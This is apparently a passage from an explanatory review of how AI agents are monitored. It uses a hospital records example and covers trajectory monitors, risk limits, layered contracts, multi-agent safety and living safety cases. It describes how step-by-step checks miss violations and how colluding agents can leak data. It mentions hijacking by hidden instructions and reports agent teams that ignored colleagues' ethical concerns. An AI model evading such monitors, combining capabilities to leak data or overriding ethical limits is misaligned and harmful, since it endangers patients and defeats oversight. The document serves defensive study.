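Each step looks routine. The agent has to read records to compare them, the hospital's contract lets the company receive names and addresses, and deleting working files is good practice. But if the spreadsheet includes diagnoses, the export breaks the contract, and after the deletion the hospital can't tell which patients to notify. A check could search the file for a column called "diagnosis", but it might miss the same information under the heading "priority group".

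To catch this, a monitor has to keep a record of relevant facts about the *trajectory*, the whole sequence of steps in a task. One method is to track information flow. The monitor labels the diagnoses as confidential when the agent reads them, copies the label to anything the agent derives from them, and blocks the export of any labelled file. Palumbo and colleagues built a system that works in a similar way. The drawback is that once the agent has read one diagnosis, the monitor may treat everything the agent writes afterwards as confidential.

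A simpler method is to limit the whole task, for example to 500 exported records a night, however many files the agent uses. A program can enforce this limit exactly, but an agent that exports 500 records every night exports 15,000 in a month.

A monitor can also add up risk. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a score s between 0 and 1 and combine the scores:

trajectory risk = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T)

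If reading scores 0.05, exporting 0.10 and deleting 0.05, the trajectory scores 0.19. A monitor with a limit of 0.15 would stop the agent before the deletion was complete, even though no step scored more than 0.10. However, the formula does not account for how the steps are related, so exporting an unrelated file would give the same score. Long tasks also accumulate high scores. A hundred steps at 0.01 each combine to 0.63, even if all of them are harmless.

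Opoku and Banahene therefore use a conformal method to set the limit from audited past runs. If the hospital has 99 such runs and tolerates a 5% risk, it chooses the highest limit at which no more than four runs were both bad and accepted, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. The chance that the next run is both bad and accepted is then at most 5%, if it comes from the same source as the audited runs. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the method treats each run as a single observation.

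They also prove that checking only the final answer can miss earlier failures. Suppose 2% of all runs pass the check despite an error in the final report, and another 6% pass with a correct-looking report after the agent used the wrong records. A perfect audit of the reports would put the failure rate at 2%, but the true rate is 8%.

### Does looking at the whole trajectory help?

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, but in one of them something earlier, such as a missing approval, makes that action a violation. A language model that saw only the final action detected 9% of the violations. The same model detected 96% when it first worked out the state of the task, including what data the agent had gathered, where the data were going and who had approved the transfer.

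A set of rules that had access to the earlier steps, but did not infer the state of the task, missed 92% of these violations. GuardAgent, a stronger system that reasons about the trajectory, missed 39%.

The comparison is small but careful. Two people labelled the tasks independently and agreed closely, and the result was similar with five different language models. However, Cong and colleagues selected violations that no single action would reveal, so the 9% figure does not show how many ordinary violations a step-by-step check would miss. The model that did better also received approval records and labels for sensitive data, which a hospital would have to keep accurate.

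False alarms are a problem here too, because the monitor wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless tasks. If violations were rare, most of its alarms would be false. The false alarm rate might be lower on ordinary tasks, because the harmless tasks in the test closely resembled the violations.

Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a company's marketing agent. Only 8% of its tasks had an outcome that broke the rules, but 61% of the risky runs contained a violation that nothing had blocked or removed. Some of these violations had not yet caused harm. For example, a draft advertisement might contain confidential prices but not have been sent. The audit took a median of 0.43 seconds per action, so a company could apply it to important actions without much delay.

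The timing of an alarm also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes after evidence of harm appears and before the harm occurs. In the hospital, an alarm when the agent first reads a record would be a guess, and an alarm at the deletion would be too late to stop the export.

To test timing, researchers need labels for individual steps. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) supplies 71,024 labelled steps from 12,536 runs. In some of these runs, an attacker hijacks the agent by hiding instructions in text that it reads. The runs are synthetic and all come from one model. A hand audit of 1,200 runs showed that the language model that screened the data had made errors on difficult harmless cases. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors did better when they summarised individual steps and then assessed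 the summaries together, but concluded that the monitors were still too unreliable for high-stakes use.

### Contracts between layers

Engineers have a way to build a guarantee for a whole system from guarantees about its parts. In an *assume–guarantee contract*, a component promises a result provided that its inputs meet a stated assumption. Each layer's promise can then serve as the next layer's assumption. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three such layers for AI agents. In the hospital, they might work like this:

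| Layer | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The agent's plan follows hospital policy |
| Operational | The plan follows hospital policy | The backup works and the database is in a condition the hospital has tested |
| Functional | The backup works and the database is in a tested condition | No command damages a record |

Bensalem and colleagues argue that the layers must be separate because the evidence for each promise becomes available at a different time. The hospital can review a plan on Monday, but it can't know whether the backup server will be working on Tuesday night. One program could perform all three checks in turn, but outsiders would find it harder to examine each check.

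The chain rule of probability gives the chance that every promise holds:

P(all hold) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given user and operational)

If three factors are each 99%, their product is about 97%. The success rates of the steps in a task multiply in the same way. Fifty steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time give about 95%, and 1,000 give only 37%. These figures assume that every failure is final, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes may do better.

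The chain rule does not require independent failures. It does require each factor to be the success rate among cases where all the earlier layers succeeded, and a test of one layer by itself does not measure that. If the hospital knows only each layer's overall success rate, it can still guarantee at least

P(user) + P(operational) + P(functional) − 2

For three layers that are each 99% reliable, the guaranteed minimum and the rate calculated as if failures were independent are both about 97%, so dependence hardly matters when every layer is very reliable. It matters more for weaker layers. In an illustration with rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, Bensalem and colleagues get a guaranteed minimum of 77.0%, compared with 78.7% if failures are treated as independent. The result rises to 85.7% if the earlier layers remove many of the cases that the later ones would get wrong, but this figure depends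 on assumed rates.

(They also offer a tighter minimum that adds the chance of each pair of layers failing together. This is actually a maximum, because it counts triple failures too often. In their own example it comes to 83.0%, above the supposedly exact value of 82.6%.)

Dependence between checks is more dangerous when the hospital uses one to back up another, because both may make the same mistakes, as judges on a committee do.

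It also makes the rates harder to measure, because steps from the same run, like merges from the same script, are not independent. Bensalem and colleagues say that no existing statistical method handles dependent steps, different kinds of layer and a shared model at once.

The rates can also change. If a database upgrade lowers the operational layer's rate from 99% to 90%, the total falls from 97% to 88%. Even perfect user and functional layers could not then raise the total above 90%.

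### Safe alone, unsafe together

The contract proposal covers a single agent and describes the extension to several agents as the most important unfinished work. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that checking agents separately is not enough. Suppose one agent can read diagnoses but cannot contact anyone outside the hospital, and another can send outside emails but cannot read diagnoses. Neither can leak a diagnosis alone, but they can if they work together.

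Formally, let cl(A) be everything a system with capabilities A can eventually do. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden. The proof needs only three capabilities: u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f that requires both u₁ and u₂. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not.

Spera accepts that the mathematics is not new, since security researchers have long studied how people combine permissions to gain access they should not have. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% had a step that needed more than one capability at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but not that they are often harmful.

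Despite the proof, the hospital can still check a combination. If it lists its agents' capabilities and the rules for combining them, a program can quickly work out everything the agents could do together. Spera claims that recognising a smallest unsafe combination is computationally hard (coNP-complete), but this can't be right unless P = NP, because a program can remove each capability in turn and repeat the quick check. Listing *all* the smallest unsafe combinations may take a long time because there can be so many. In practice, writing the rules is probably harder, since the hospital may not realise that two capabilities combine.

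Agents can also influence how other agents behave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, the single agents and teams wrote business proposals for situations in which real companies had faced legal action. In two others, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source gave single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and teams 0.38.

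Single agents refused more requests, but this explained only about 22% of the difference in the proposals. The transcripts suggest two other causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and the agents doing those tasks overlooked the ethical limits on the whole project. Agents that raised concerns had little effect, because others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. A hospital could have the same problem if a manager agent knew to be careful with twins but told the agent writing the merge commands only to "merge all matches".

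A newer model reduced the difference in some tasks but not in others:

| Task | Team's ethics score below single agent's, Opus 4.1 | Team's ethics score below single agent's, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Shen and colleagues found no general difference between teams and single agents for the two GPT models they tested. Teams are therefore not always less ethical than their members, and better training may solve much of the problem. But a good result for one agent did not reliably predict a good result for a team, so a hospital should test the team it intends to use.

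### When the system or the world changes

Suppose a hospital's new registration form fills in 1 January whenever a clerk leaves the birth date blank. The merge script has not changed, but more records from different people now seem to match. The hospital's old evidence about the script no longer applies, just as a statistical certificate stops applying when the generator changes.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, propose a way to detect such changes. Engineers often prove that a system is safe according to a mathematical model of its surroundings. The monitor checks whether the model still predicts what happens:

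1. The model gives a probability for each possible next event.
2. The monitor observes the actual event and scores the prediction.
3. It updates the average score and calculates a range that should contain the true average.

One possible score is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model predicts that clerks will later reverse 1% of merges. The score is 0.0002 for a merge that stands and 1.96 for one that a clerk reverses. The average score will be about 0.02 if the prediction is right and about 0.10 if clerks reverse 5% of merges.

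The hospital will want to look at the result every night. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for one look, but with repeated looks it will eventually exclude the true value by chance. Henzinger and colleagues use a *confidence sequence*, a series of wider intervals with a 95% chance that every night's interval contains the true average. By their formula, the monitor would typically need about 1,000 merges to detect the change from 1% to 5%. By then clerks would have reversed about 50 of them instead of the expected ten.

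Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on eight small simulated systems, not on language models. They compared the true model of each system with a distorted one. When the distortion was severe, the monitor identified the better model after about 30 to 50 observations on average. With milder distortions, it did so after about 70 to 105 observations in five systems and was still inconclusive after 1,000 in the other three.

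The method also requires data on every event the monitor predicts. It can count reversed merges, but not false merges that nobody has noticed. Because the score is an average over the whole history, years of good predictions can hide a recent problem. The hospital could restart the monitor every month, but it would have to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

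Once a monitor finds a change, the hospital has to work out which of its earlier conclusions still hold. It can do this with the help of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers traditionally write safety cases as long documents, which soon become outdated if developers release a new version of the system every week.

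Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a "living" safety case that software can rebuild when the evidence changes. Each claim records what someone measured, the result, the conditions and a digital fingerprint of the file they tested. If a developer alters the merge script, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the claim, and the software can block the new version until someone repeats the test. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype and one case study.

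The software also needs rules for combining claims, and if these are wrong, an automatic safety case can reach the wrong conclusion even when it is up to date. In one example, two models have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and Zhao suggests that a cautious rule would give the pair the lower score, 0.6. That rule is not cautious enough if the scores are success rates and the task needs both models to be right, because the combined rate could then be as low as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

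### Safety as a continuing task

Großmann argues that these problems are permanent. The argument is roughly:

1. People disagree about what AI systems should do, and their views change, partly because of AI.
2. Even if people agree on a target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in all the conditions it may encounter.
3. Even systems that meet their targets can cause harm when they interact with each other and with society.
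4. Therefore, safety is a continuing task and not a property that someone can verify once.

The second premise rests partly on scale. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day. For the third premise, Großmann gives the example of software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The police then record more crime there, so the software sends even more police, even if every record is accurate.

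This is a good argument against permanently approving a general-purpose agent. It is much weaker for narrow claims. For example, a proof that last night's script backed up every record remains valid even if social values change. Großmann accepts that systems can meet well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

Continuous monitoring also depends on someone's idea of what counts as bad. If people disagree about what AI systems should do, as the first premise states, they will also disagree about which effects a monitor should report. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that nobody can list every harmful intention in advance, so nobody can give a monitor a complete list. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor avoids part of this problem by checking only whether predictions come true. But a model that predicts 1% of merges will be false gets an excellent score if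 exactly 1% are, even though those merges still mix up patients' records.

Monitoring makes the judgement easier in one respect, because people can look at what happened instead of imagining it. A hospital that sees a doctor misled by a merged record can write a rule it would not have thought of beforehand. But the hospital still has to decide whether the merge was a failure if the doctor noticed in time and the patient was unharmed.
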